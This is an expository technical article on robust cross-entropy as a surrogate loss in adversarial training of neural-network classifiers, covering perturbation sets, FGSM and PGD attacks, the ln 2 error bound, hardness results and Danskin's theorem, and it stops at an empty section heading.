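# Robust cross-entropy loss as a surrogate for the robust 0-1 loss in adversarial training

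## Classifiers, test-time adversaries and the losses that measure them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples and can become very accurate on new examples of the same kind. But their accuracy often collapses when someone makes small changes to the inputs to cause errors. Adversarial training, a common defence, repeatedly finds harmful changes to the training inputs and trains the network to classify the changed inputs correctly.

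The defender wants few errors under the worst allowed change, but training minimises the robust cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer. Robust cross-entropy is therefore a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise and stands in for the loss the defender cares about.

### Logits, probabilities and margins

A network for K classes takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes K real numbers z₁(x), …, z_K(x), called logits. A logit is a raw score with no fixed scale, and it may be negative. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

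$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the predicted class is also the most probable one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the outputs, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The outputs are not necessarily accurate probabilities, because the formula does not guarantee that a network is right nine times out of ten when it assigns a probability of 0.9.

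If y is the true class, the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$m(x, y) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

A positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative margin means an error. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which we count as an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) instead counts ties as correct, since it uses the negative of the margin and counts an error only when that value is strictly positive. Under that rule, a network that gave every class the same logit on every input would never make an error, which counting ties as errors avoids. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, so the choice matters mainly in proofs.

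### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network classifies correctly and an altered copy that it misclassifies, though the two look identical to a human.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r, with every pixel still in its legal range. A gradient-based search cannot use a yes-or-no condition like whether the network gives the label. So even this first paper replaced the condition with a continuous loss, and minimised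 a weighted sum of that loss and the size of r.

The search succeeded for every sample on every network studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% of the predictions correct, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

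Attacks on simpler classifiers are older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known instances to 1988. It also credits a second group with independently finding the gradient-based method in 2013. That group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), showed that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade.

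*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause this vulnerability, which had first been attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Adding a change η to the input x of a linear score w·x moves the score by w·η. If no entry of η can exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by giving every entry the size ε and the sign of the matching weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score then rises by εmn. For example, if an MNIST image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.1, and ε = 0.1, the attacker raises the score by 7.84. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.28, which is why noise does so little harm.

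Goodfellow and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by using the sign of the loss gradient instead of the sign of the weights. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a simple softmax classifier err on 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### The test-time adversary and the perturbation set

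The attackers in these experiments act after training. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and contrast it with poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. Robust cross-entropy measures resistance to evasion only. The name "adversarial training" can mislead because the defender, not an attacker, adds the altered inputs to the training process, with their correct labels.

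The test-time adversary knows the trained classifier and the true label, and may replace an input x with any member of a fixed perturbation set N(x). Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because it also covers weaker attackers. If no member of N(x) fools the classifier, an attacker who knows less and is restricted to N(x) must also fail.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, allow N(x) to be any non-empty neighbourhood. In practice researchers mostly use balls around x, and two of these recur throughout the literature:

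$$N_\infty(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad N_2(x) = \Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon\Big\}$$

An adversary limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε may change every pixel by up to ε. In an ℓ2 ball, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The same ε therefore allows a much larger total change in the ℓ∞ ball. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 stays inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, but the Euclidean length of that change is 2.8.

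Goodfellow and colleagues justified using a small ℓ∞ ball by noting that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Other applications call for other sets. No ball describes the attacker's options in the PDF case, where Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a file and that adding content may change several features at once.

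Every statement about robustness is relative to N(x). A network that withstands all changes in a small ℓ∞ ball may still misclassify a rotated image. The definitions also hold the label y fixed across N(x), which is reasonable when the changes are too small to alter what the image shows. If ε is so large that N(x) contains an image most people would put in another class, the definitions penalise a network for classifying that image as those people would.

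### Four losses

The 0-1 loss counts errors, and the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\ell_{01}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m(x,y) > 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{CE}(x,y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

Each has a robust version, which takes the worst value over the perturbation set:

$$\tilde\ell_{01}(x,y) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell_{01}(x',y) \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_{CE}(x,y) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell_{CE}(x',y)$$

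The robust 0-1 loss is 1 if the network misclassifies at least one member of N(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of this loss over the data, and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The robust cross-entropy is the worst-case cross-entropy averaged over the data. Both balls contain x itself, so each robust loss is at least as large as its ordinary counterpart.

Cross-entropy depends on the probability a classifier gives the true class, while the 0-1 loss depends only on whether its prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.605 when it is 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The deeper network in the 2014 experiment had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, which left at most 2.4% on average for the true class. Its mean cross-entropy on those images was therefore at least 3.7, but its 0-1 loss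 on each was 1, the same as for a near miss.

Biggio and colleagues observe that an attacker only needs to cross the decision boundary, but they recommend pushing on to a confident error, because a defender can correct a marginal one by shifting the threshold slightly. Crossing the boundary already raises the robust 0-1 loss to its maximum, so pushing further can increase only the cross-entropy.

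### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sees two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and chooses among cat, dog and fox with these logits:

$$z_{cat} = 10x_1 - 3, \qquad z_{dog} = 10x_2 - 4, \qquad z_{fox} = 0$$

The input is (0.5, 0.5), the true class is cat, and the adversary may move each feature by at most 0.1, which is an ℓ∞ ball. Dividing through by the cat term in the softmax gives the cross-entropy as

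$$\ell_{CE} = \ln\left(1 + e^{z_{dog} - z_{cat}} + e^{z_{fox} - z_{cat}}\right)$$

This grows when the cat logit falls or the dog logit rises. The worst input in N(x) is therefore (0.4, 0.6), which has the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂ that the rules allow.

| | Original input (0.5, 0.5) | Worst input (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |
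| Margin | 1 | −1 |
| 0-1 loss | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | 1.408 |

For this input, the ordinary 0-1 loss is 0 and the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.408, while the robust 0-1 loss is 1 and the robust cross-entropy is 1.408. The shape of the perturbation set matters as well as its size. With ε cut to 0.05, the ℓ∞ adversary can still bring cat and dog to a tie at 1.5 each, which counts as an error. An ℓ2 adversary with the same ε can lower the margin only to about 0.29, so the prediction stays correct.

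The exact maximum was easy to find here because the logits are linear. For a deep network, it is usually infeasible to compute, and published figures for robust cross-entropy are then lower or upper bounds. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in repeated steps, gives a lower bound, the highest loss it has found. A certificate gives a proven upper bound. In the example with ε = 0.1, the true value is 1.408. A weak attack that moved each feature by just 0.04 would find a loss of 0.703 and no error. A crude certificate might let all three logits move by 1 in the harmful direction, although the fox logit is constant, and would give 1.551.

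### What a low robust cross-entropy might mean

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out worst-case loss as the objective for training robust networks, on the grounds that if the loss is close to zero for every allowed change to the input, no allowed change fools the network. This holds for cross-entropy because, suitably scaled, it is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

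Real networks seldom reach a robust loss near zero. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified only 46% of images correctly against their strongest attacks. At that level the two losses can rank networks differently. Suppose two networks for a two-class problem are tested on two inputs. The first network has worst-case cross-entropies of 0.1 and 5.0, an average of 2.55, and the adversary can fool it on one input. The second has 0.8 on both. Its average is far lower, but a cross-entropy of 0.8 means that the true class gets a probability of only 0.45, so the adversary can fool it on both inputs.

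A two-input example built to show a conflict is little evidence of how often conflicts occur in real training, but it does show that the link between the losses needs an argument. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, ask what guarantees cross-entropy offers as a surrogate at all. For the adversarial setting, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) treats the idea that minimising the surrogate also minimises the error as a hope that still needs proof. Robey and colleagues argue that having the adversary maximise a surrogate voids the guarantees altogether. The dispute is over what a network's robust cross-entropy implies about its robust error when that cross-entropy is low but not close to zero.

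## Why the robust 0-1 loss gives no gradient, and how cross-entropy bounds it

The direct way to train a robust classifier would be to adjust its weights to minimize the robust error on the training data. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the robust 0-1 loss, so gradient descent would leave the weights where they are.

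### Flat steps

A classifier with one input feature and two classes, +1 and −1, illustrates the problem. It computes a score s(x) = wx + b and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The score is the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1, so for an example of class +1 it equals the margin. If w = 1 and b = −0.8, a single training example x = 1 with label +1 has a score of 0.2 and is classified correctly. An adversary who can move x by up to ε = 0.3 lowers the score most by moving it to x′ = 0.7, where the score is −0.1 and the prediction is wrong, so the robust 0-1 loss is 1.

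With w fixed at 1, the lowest score in N(x) is 0.7 + b, so the loss is 1 when b is at most −0.7 and 0 when b is larger. The graph of the loss against b is two horizontal lines with a jump at b = −0.7. The slope is zero at both b = −5 and b = −0.8, even though a small increase from −0.8 would fix the error. The slope is undefined at the jump.

The same holds for any network whose logits change continuously with its weights. If some input in N(x) has a negative margin, a small enough change to the weights leaves that margin negative, so the loss stays at 1. If every margin in N(x) is positive, a small enough change leaves them all positive, so the loss stays at 0. The loss can jump only at weights where the smallest margin in N(x) is zero, and in an ordinary network these weights form a thin boundary in weight space. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

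Taking the maximum over perturbations doesn't remove the flatness, because the largest of a set of zeros and ones is still zero or one. Averaging over n training examples gives a step function with n + 1 possible values, which is flat between jumps. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the error over the whole distribution may vary smoothly with the weights, but training estimates its gradient by averaging the gradients of single examples, which are all zero. The 0-1 loss is also flat as a function of the input, so the adversary has no gradient to follow either.

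Bhagoji and colleagues say surrogates are used because the 0-1 loss is non-differentiable, and Robey and colleagues say it is because the loss is discontinuous in the weights. The flatness of the 0-1 loss is a bigger problem for gradient descent than either. The hinge loss, a common surrogate, also has a point where it is not differentiable, but gradient descent still works because the slope on one side of that point gives a direction to move in.

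### Direct minimisation is hard even for linear classifiers

A search that does not use gradients might still find the weights with the lowest robust error. Theorists have studied this mostly for linear classifiers, which they call halfspaces because each one splits the input space in two along a flat boundary. Computing the robust error for a given set of weights is easy, but searching over the weights is difficult. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) points out that a halfspace's robust error equals the share of examples whose score, after the weights are rescaled, fails to clear a margin as large as the adversary's radius.

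That search is hard even without an adversary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) that minimising the robust 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general even when ε = 0, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which no fast algorithm is known. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves a version of this for inputs made of zeros and ones. Suppose a rule of the form "feature 3 and feature 8 are both on" fits 99% of the examples. A halfspace can express any such rule, so some halfspace also fits 99%. It is still NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on even 51%, although always predicting the more common class gets at least half of them right.

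These results depend on the best classifier getting some examples wrong. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that if some halfspace has zero robust error on the data, an efficient algorithm can find one for the usual balls and many other perturbation sets. If two weight vectors both classify every allowed input correctly, so does any weighted average of them. The solutions therefore form a convex set, which standard methods can locate by repeatedly cutting away regions that cannot contain it. When no halfspace has zero robust error, the algorithm must also choose which examples to misclassify, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for random label errors, which are less harmful than arbitrary ones.

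Accepting a slightly worse answer makes the problem only partly easier. Diakonikolas and colleagues let the algorithm return a halfspace whose error against an adversary with a 10% smaller radius is up to 1.1 times the lowest possible robust error at the full radius. For ℓ2 perturbations of radius γ, with inputs scaled to lie in a unit ball, their method's running time still grows exponentially in 1/γ². For ℓ∞ perturbations, it grows like the number of features raised to a power of order 1/γ², so halving the radius roughly quadruples the exponent. They prove, under a standard complexity assumption, that no algorithm that must return a halfspace can run much faster in the ℓ∞ case if the reduction in radius is small enough.

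An algorithm might avoid some of this difficulty by returning another kind of classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the NP-hardness proofs cover only algorithms that return a halfspace, and that the evidence against other algorithms rests on cryptographic or average-case assumptions. Well-behaved inputs also help. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm for a broad family of bell-shaped input distributions that nearly matches the best halfspace's ordinary error and leaves few inputs near its decision boundary. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows roughly as the inverse square of the error tolerance. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that some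 difficulty remains even with Gaussian inputs, no adversary and boundaries that pass through the origin. If a problem widely used in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within about 1/√(log d) of the best, where d is the number of features.

### The ln 2 bound

Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the logits, so it avoids the flat steps of the 0-1 loss. It also gives an upper bound on the number of errors.

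Suppose the classifier makes an error on an input x with true class y. Then some other class k has a logit at least as large as the true class's logit. The softmax preserves order, so p_k(x) ≥ p_y(x). These two probabilities add up to at most 1, and the smaller of them is therefore at most 1/2:

$$m(x,y) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p_y(x) \le \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_{CE}(x,y) = -\ln p_y(x) \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

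So whenever the 0-1 loss is 1, the cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least 1. Whenever the 0-1 loss is 0, the cross-entropy is still not negative, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Together these cases give, for every input and label,

$$\ell_{01}(x,y) \le \frac{\ell_{CE}(x,y)}{\ln 2}$$

To bring in the adversary, suppose that some x′ in N(x) causes an error. The cross-entropy at x′ is then at least ln 2, and the largest cross-entropy over N(x) is at least as large as the value at x′. If no input in N(x) causes an error, the robust 0-1 loss is 0 and there is nothing to prove. The inequality therefore survives the maximum, and averaging both sides over the data preserves it again:

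$$\tilde\ell_{01}(x,y) \le \frac{\tilde\ell_{CE}(x,y)}{\ln 2}, \qquad\qquad \text{robust error} \le \frac{\text{robust cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}$$

The proof holds even if the input that causes the error is not the one with the highest cross-entropy, which can happen with three or more classes.

Many papers state the result more simply, as "cross-entropy upper-bounds the 0-1 loss". Bhagoji and colleagues, Robey and colleagues, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) all describe cross-entropy this way. With natural logarithms, the claim is false for any error in which the true class gets a probability between about 0.37 and 0.5, since the cross-entropy is then below 1. The claim is true with base-2 logarithms, because switching to base 2 divides the cross-entropy by ln 2, which makes it at least 1 on every error. Zhang and colleagues use base 2 for the two-class version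 in their list of losses, while *Bound to Disagree* (2026) defines cross-entropy with the natural logarithm, as most deep-learning software does.

Cross-entropy with natural logarithms also bounds the 0-1 loss without any factor if that loss is defined differently. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) defines the 0-1 loss as 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true class. This is the chance of an error if the classifier picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The bound holds because −ln p ≥ 1 − p. For a network that always predicts its most probable class, the factor is necessary. It doesn't change which weights minimise the loss, but it does change the bound on errors that a given loss value implies.

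### One gradient step on the small classifier

For two classes, softmax cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, as *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) notes. For an input of class +1 with score s, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). In the example above, the score is 0.2 at the original input, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.598, and −0.1 at the worst input, which gives 0.744.

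As long as w stays at 1, the worst input is x′ = 0.7 whatever the value of b. The robust cross-entropy is then an explicit function of b, with an explicit slope:

$$\tilde\ell_{CE}(b) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(0.7+b)}\right), \qquad \frac{d\tilde\ell_{CE}}{db} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{0.7+b}}$$

At b = −0.8 the slope is −0.525. A gradient step of size 0.2 on b alone adds 0.2 × 0.525 = 0.105 and gives b ≈ −0.695. The lowest score in N(x) is now about 0.005, which is positive, so the robust error falls from 1 to 0.

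| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| b | −0.8 | −0.695 |
| Lowest score in N(x) | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| Robust 0-1 loss | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of the robust 0-1 loss in b | 0 | 0 |
| Robust cross-entropy | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Robust cross-entropy divided by ln 2 | 1.074 | 0.996 |

A step of the same size on the ordinary cross-entropy would have left the adversary able to cause an error. The slope at the original input is only −0.450, so the step gives b ≈ −0.710 and a lowest score of −0.010. A second ordinary step would have been enough here, so the difference is small. But the slope of the ordinary loss gets closer to zero as the score at the original input rises, whether or not the adversary can still cause an error.

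### How loose the bound is

After the step, the robust cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is 0.996. This is an upper bound on the robust 0-1 loss, which is either 0 or 1 for a single example, so any value below 1 means the adversary cannot cause an error on that example. An average of 0.996 over many examples would show only that the adversary can cause errors on at most 99.6% of them.

| Robust cross-entropy | Highest robust error the bound allows |
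|---|---|
| 0.007 | 1% |
| 0.035 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.693 or more | 100% |

Datasets can come very close to these limits. For example, a robust cross-entropy of 0.35 is consistent with a robust error of either 50% or zero. The error is 50% if the adversary can force a tie between two classes, but no more, on half of the examples, giving each a loss of 0.693, while the worst-case loss on the other half is close to zero. If instead every example has a worst-case loss of 0.35, the true class always keeps a probability of at least 0.70, so the robust error is zero.

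With more classes, a wider range of loss values leaves it unclear whether a single example is safe from the adversary. A correct prediction among K classes needs only slightly more than 1/K of the probability, so its cross-entropy can be anything up to ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. A worst-case loss below ln 2 proves that the example is safe, a loss of ln K or more proves that it is not, and a loss in between proves neither. Robey and colleagues object that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large even when there is no error. For softmax cross-entropy, this can happen only if the number of classes grows without limit, because the loss of a correct prediction is always below ln K.

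Cross-entropy has no upper limit on wrong predictions, so a few of them can dominate the average. If 1% of examples have a worst-case loss of 100 and the rest have almost none, the robust cross-entropy is about 1, while the robust error is only 1%. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a worst-case surrogate may be a loose bound on robust error in complex problems.

The bound is more informative as a lower limit on the robust cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of images under attack, so its exact robust cross-entropy, averaged over all the attacked images, was at least 0.54 × ln 2, or about 0.37.

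The argument so far uses the exact robust cross-entropy. An upper bound from a certificate also works, because any number above the exact value also limits the robust error. An attack finds only a lower estimate, which cannot replace the exact value. In the one-dimensional example before the gradient step, an attack that moved x by only 0.1 would find a cross-entropy of 0.644. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.93, which is below 1 and so seems to rule out an error, but the adversary can cause one by moving x by 0.3.

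### Hinge, exponential and cross-entropy

Many other losses are also upper bounds on the 0-1 loss. *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity* (2016) proves that any function of the margin is an upper bound if it is at least 1 for margins of zero or less and nonnegative for positive margins. Zhang and colleagues list four common choices for two-class problems, and their guarantee also requires a loss of at least 1 at zero margin. The values below are for a margin α.

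| Loss | Formula | α = −3 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if α ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 20.09 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy, base 2 | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | 4.40 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | 2.00 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.005 |

None of these losses rises as the margin grows, so with two classes the input with the smallest margin is a worst case for all of them. They differ in how strongly each example affects the weights. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 until the margin reaches 1 and zero slope after that, so examples with larger margins stop influencing training. The exponential loss is very steep for bad errors, with a slope of about −22,000 at a margin of −10, so a single mislabelled example could dominate a training step. The sigmoid loss is closest to the 0-1 loss but shares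 some of its flatness, with a slope of only −0.01 at a margin of −3. Cross-entropy behaves much like the hinge loss on bad errors and like a mild exponential on correct predictions, where its slope shrinks but never reaches zero.

Hinge, exponential and cross-entropy are also convex, which makes them tractable for linear classifiers. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin of a linear classifier by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so with labels y = ±1 the robust cross-entropy is

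$$\ln\left(1 + \exp\left(-y(w\cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\right)\right)$$

This is convex in w and b, and standard methods can get as close to its minimum as desired in polynomial time. But the hardness results imply that, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, the weights found this way cannot always have the lowest robust error. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result showing that minimising a convex surrogate can also give a poor error without an adversary. Even with Gaussian inputs, the ratio of that error to the best possible error can grow without limit as the best error approaches zero. With an adversary, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) proves that on some data the robust version of a convex loss can approach its minimum while the robust error does not approach its own.

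A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights whichever of these surrogates it uses, so convexity does not explain why cross-entropy became standard. A better explanation is the form of its gradient. Writing the loss in terms of the logits and differentiating gives

$$\ell_{CE} = -z_y + \ln\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and foxes, the true class was cat and the probabilities at the worst input were 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so the gradient is (−0.755, 0.665, 0.090). Moving against it raises the cat logit, lowers the dog logit almost as much, and lowers the fox logit slightly. No entry can exceed 1 in size, so a single bad example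 cannot dominate the rest at the logits. The gradient is exactly zero only when the true class has all the probability.

García Trillos and García Trillos use "0-1 loss" to mean one minus p_y, the probability the model gives the true class. This loss is smooth, like cross-entropy, but its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. If an adversary has pushed p_y down to 0.01, the gradient is one hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient, on the kind of example that robust training needs to correct.

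García Trillos and García Trillos observe that most training routines in data science already minimise cross-entropy. Ordinary training is the special case of robust training in which N(x) contains only x. To make training robust, a developer can keep the network, loss function and gradient code, and change only the inputs on which the code evaluates the loss.

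## How adversarial training minimises robust cross-entropy

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, in which θ stands for all the network's weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell_{CE}(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the adversary searches for the allowed input with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights to make this highest loss small on average, in practice over a training set. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics, which began in 1939. For a deep network, the loss is not convex in the weights or concave in the input, so no efficient method is sure to find the best solution to either the maximisation or the minimisation.

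### The training loop

The standard procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the training set.
2. For each example, pick a random point in N(x) and run PGD from there, with the weights fixed, to find an input x′ with a high cross-entropy.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at x′ with respect to the weights, using the true label and treating x′ as a constant.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
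5. Return to step 1 with the new weights.

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, warns that adversarial training with PGD requires a lot of computation. Every PGD step needs its own gradient, so with a seven-step attack each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

### PGD and its one-step precursor

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

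$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{CE}(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

This finds the worst input in an ℓ∞ ball if the loss is linear across the ball. When the loss curves, the gradient at x may point the wrong way further out. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{CE}(\theta; x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

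The projection Π returns the input to N(x) if a step has moved it outside. For an ℓ∞ ball, it clips each pixel to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because every pixel then moves by exactly α, which makes α easier to choose. Cevher considers "descent" a misnomer because the method increases the loss, but it is also descent on the negative of the loss.

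On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and seven steps of size 2. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14, but the ball is 16 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other.

The extra steps matter a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM test images and 90.3% of unaltered ones, but 0.0% of images from seven-step PGD. FGSM produces such a restricted set of images that the network can overfit to them. For small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar inputs, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

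PGD can also miss the worst input. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and a score s, which predicts class +1 when s is positive:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -2x), \qquad s = b - h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose b = 0.55, the input is x = 0.1 with true class +1, and ε = 0.4, so N(x) runs from −0.3 to 0.5. The score falls as x increases from 0.1, so PGD started there with steps of 0.1 moves right to 0.5 and stays there. The score at 0.5 is 0.05 and the cross-entropy is 0.668, so PGD finds no error. But x′ = −0.3 is misclassified, with a score of −0.05 and a cross-entropy of 0.718. PGD reaches that input only if it starts below zero. A uniformly random start is below zero 37.5% of the time, and at least one of five independent starts is below zero about 90% of the time.

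### Danskin's theorem

The worst input depends on the weights, but step 3 of the training loop treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. For a single example, let φ(θ) be the exact robust cross-entropy. The theorem requires N(x) to be compact, which for these sets means closed and bounded, as both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls are. The loss must be differentiable in the weights for every x′, and this gradient must vary continuously with the weights and x′ together. The rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is then

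$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^* \in X^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_{CE}(\theta; x^*, y)$$

where X*(θ) is the set of all worst inputs. If there is only one worst input x*, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the cross-entropy at x*. The defender can then find the worst input, hold it fixed and differentiate as in ordinary training. A small change to the weights may shift the worst input slightly, but near a maximum this shift has almost no effect on the loss.

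Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Many use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so their loss has kinks where z = 0. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks are harmless because training will almost never land exactly on one.

A subtler problem arises when several inputs tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers the robust loss, if that gradient is nonzero and the step is small enough. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this. The proof by Mądry and colleagues shows that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. With one worst input, the loss must then fall in the opposite direction, but with several it can rise in both directions. Cevher's example is the maximum of θδ over all δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|.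 At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and any step against it makes θ negative, which increases |θ|.

Near ties between worst-case inputs are common in deep networks, even if exact ties may be rare. In a seminar talk, Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate inputs with similar losses. An update of ordinary size may lower the loss at one of these inputs while another becomes the new worst case. Latorre and colleagues propose combining many maximisers to find a direction that lowers the robust loss. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. Ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot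 explain why.

### When PGD finds only an approximate maximum

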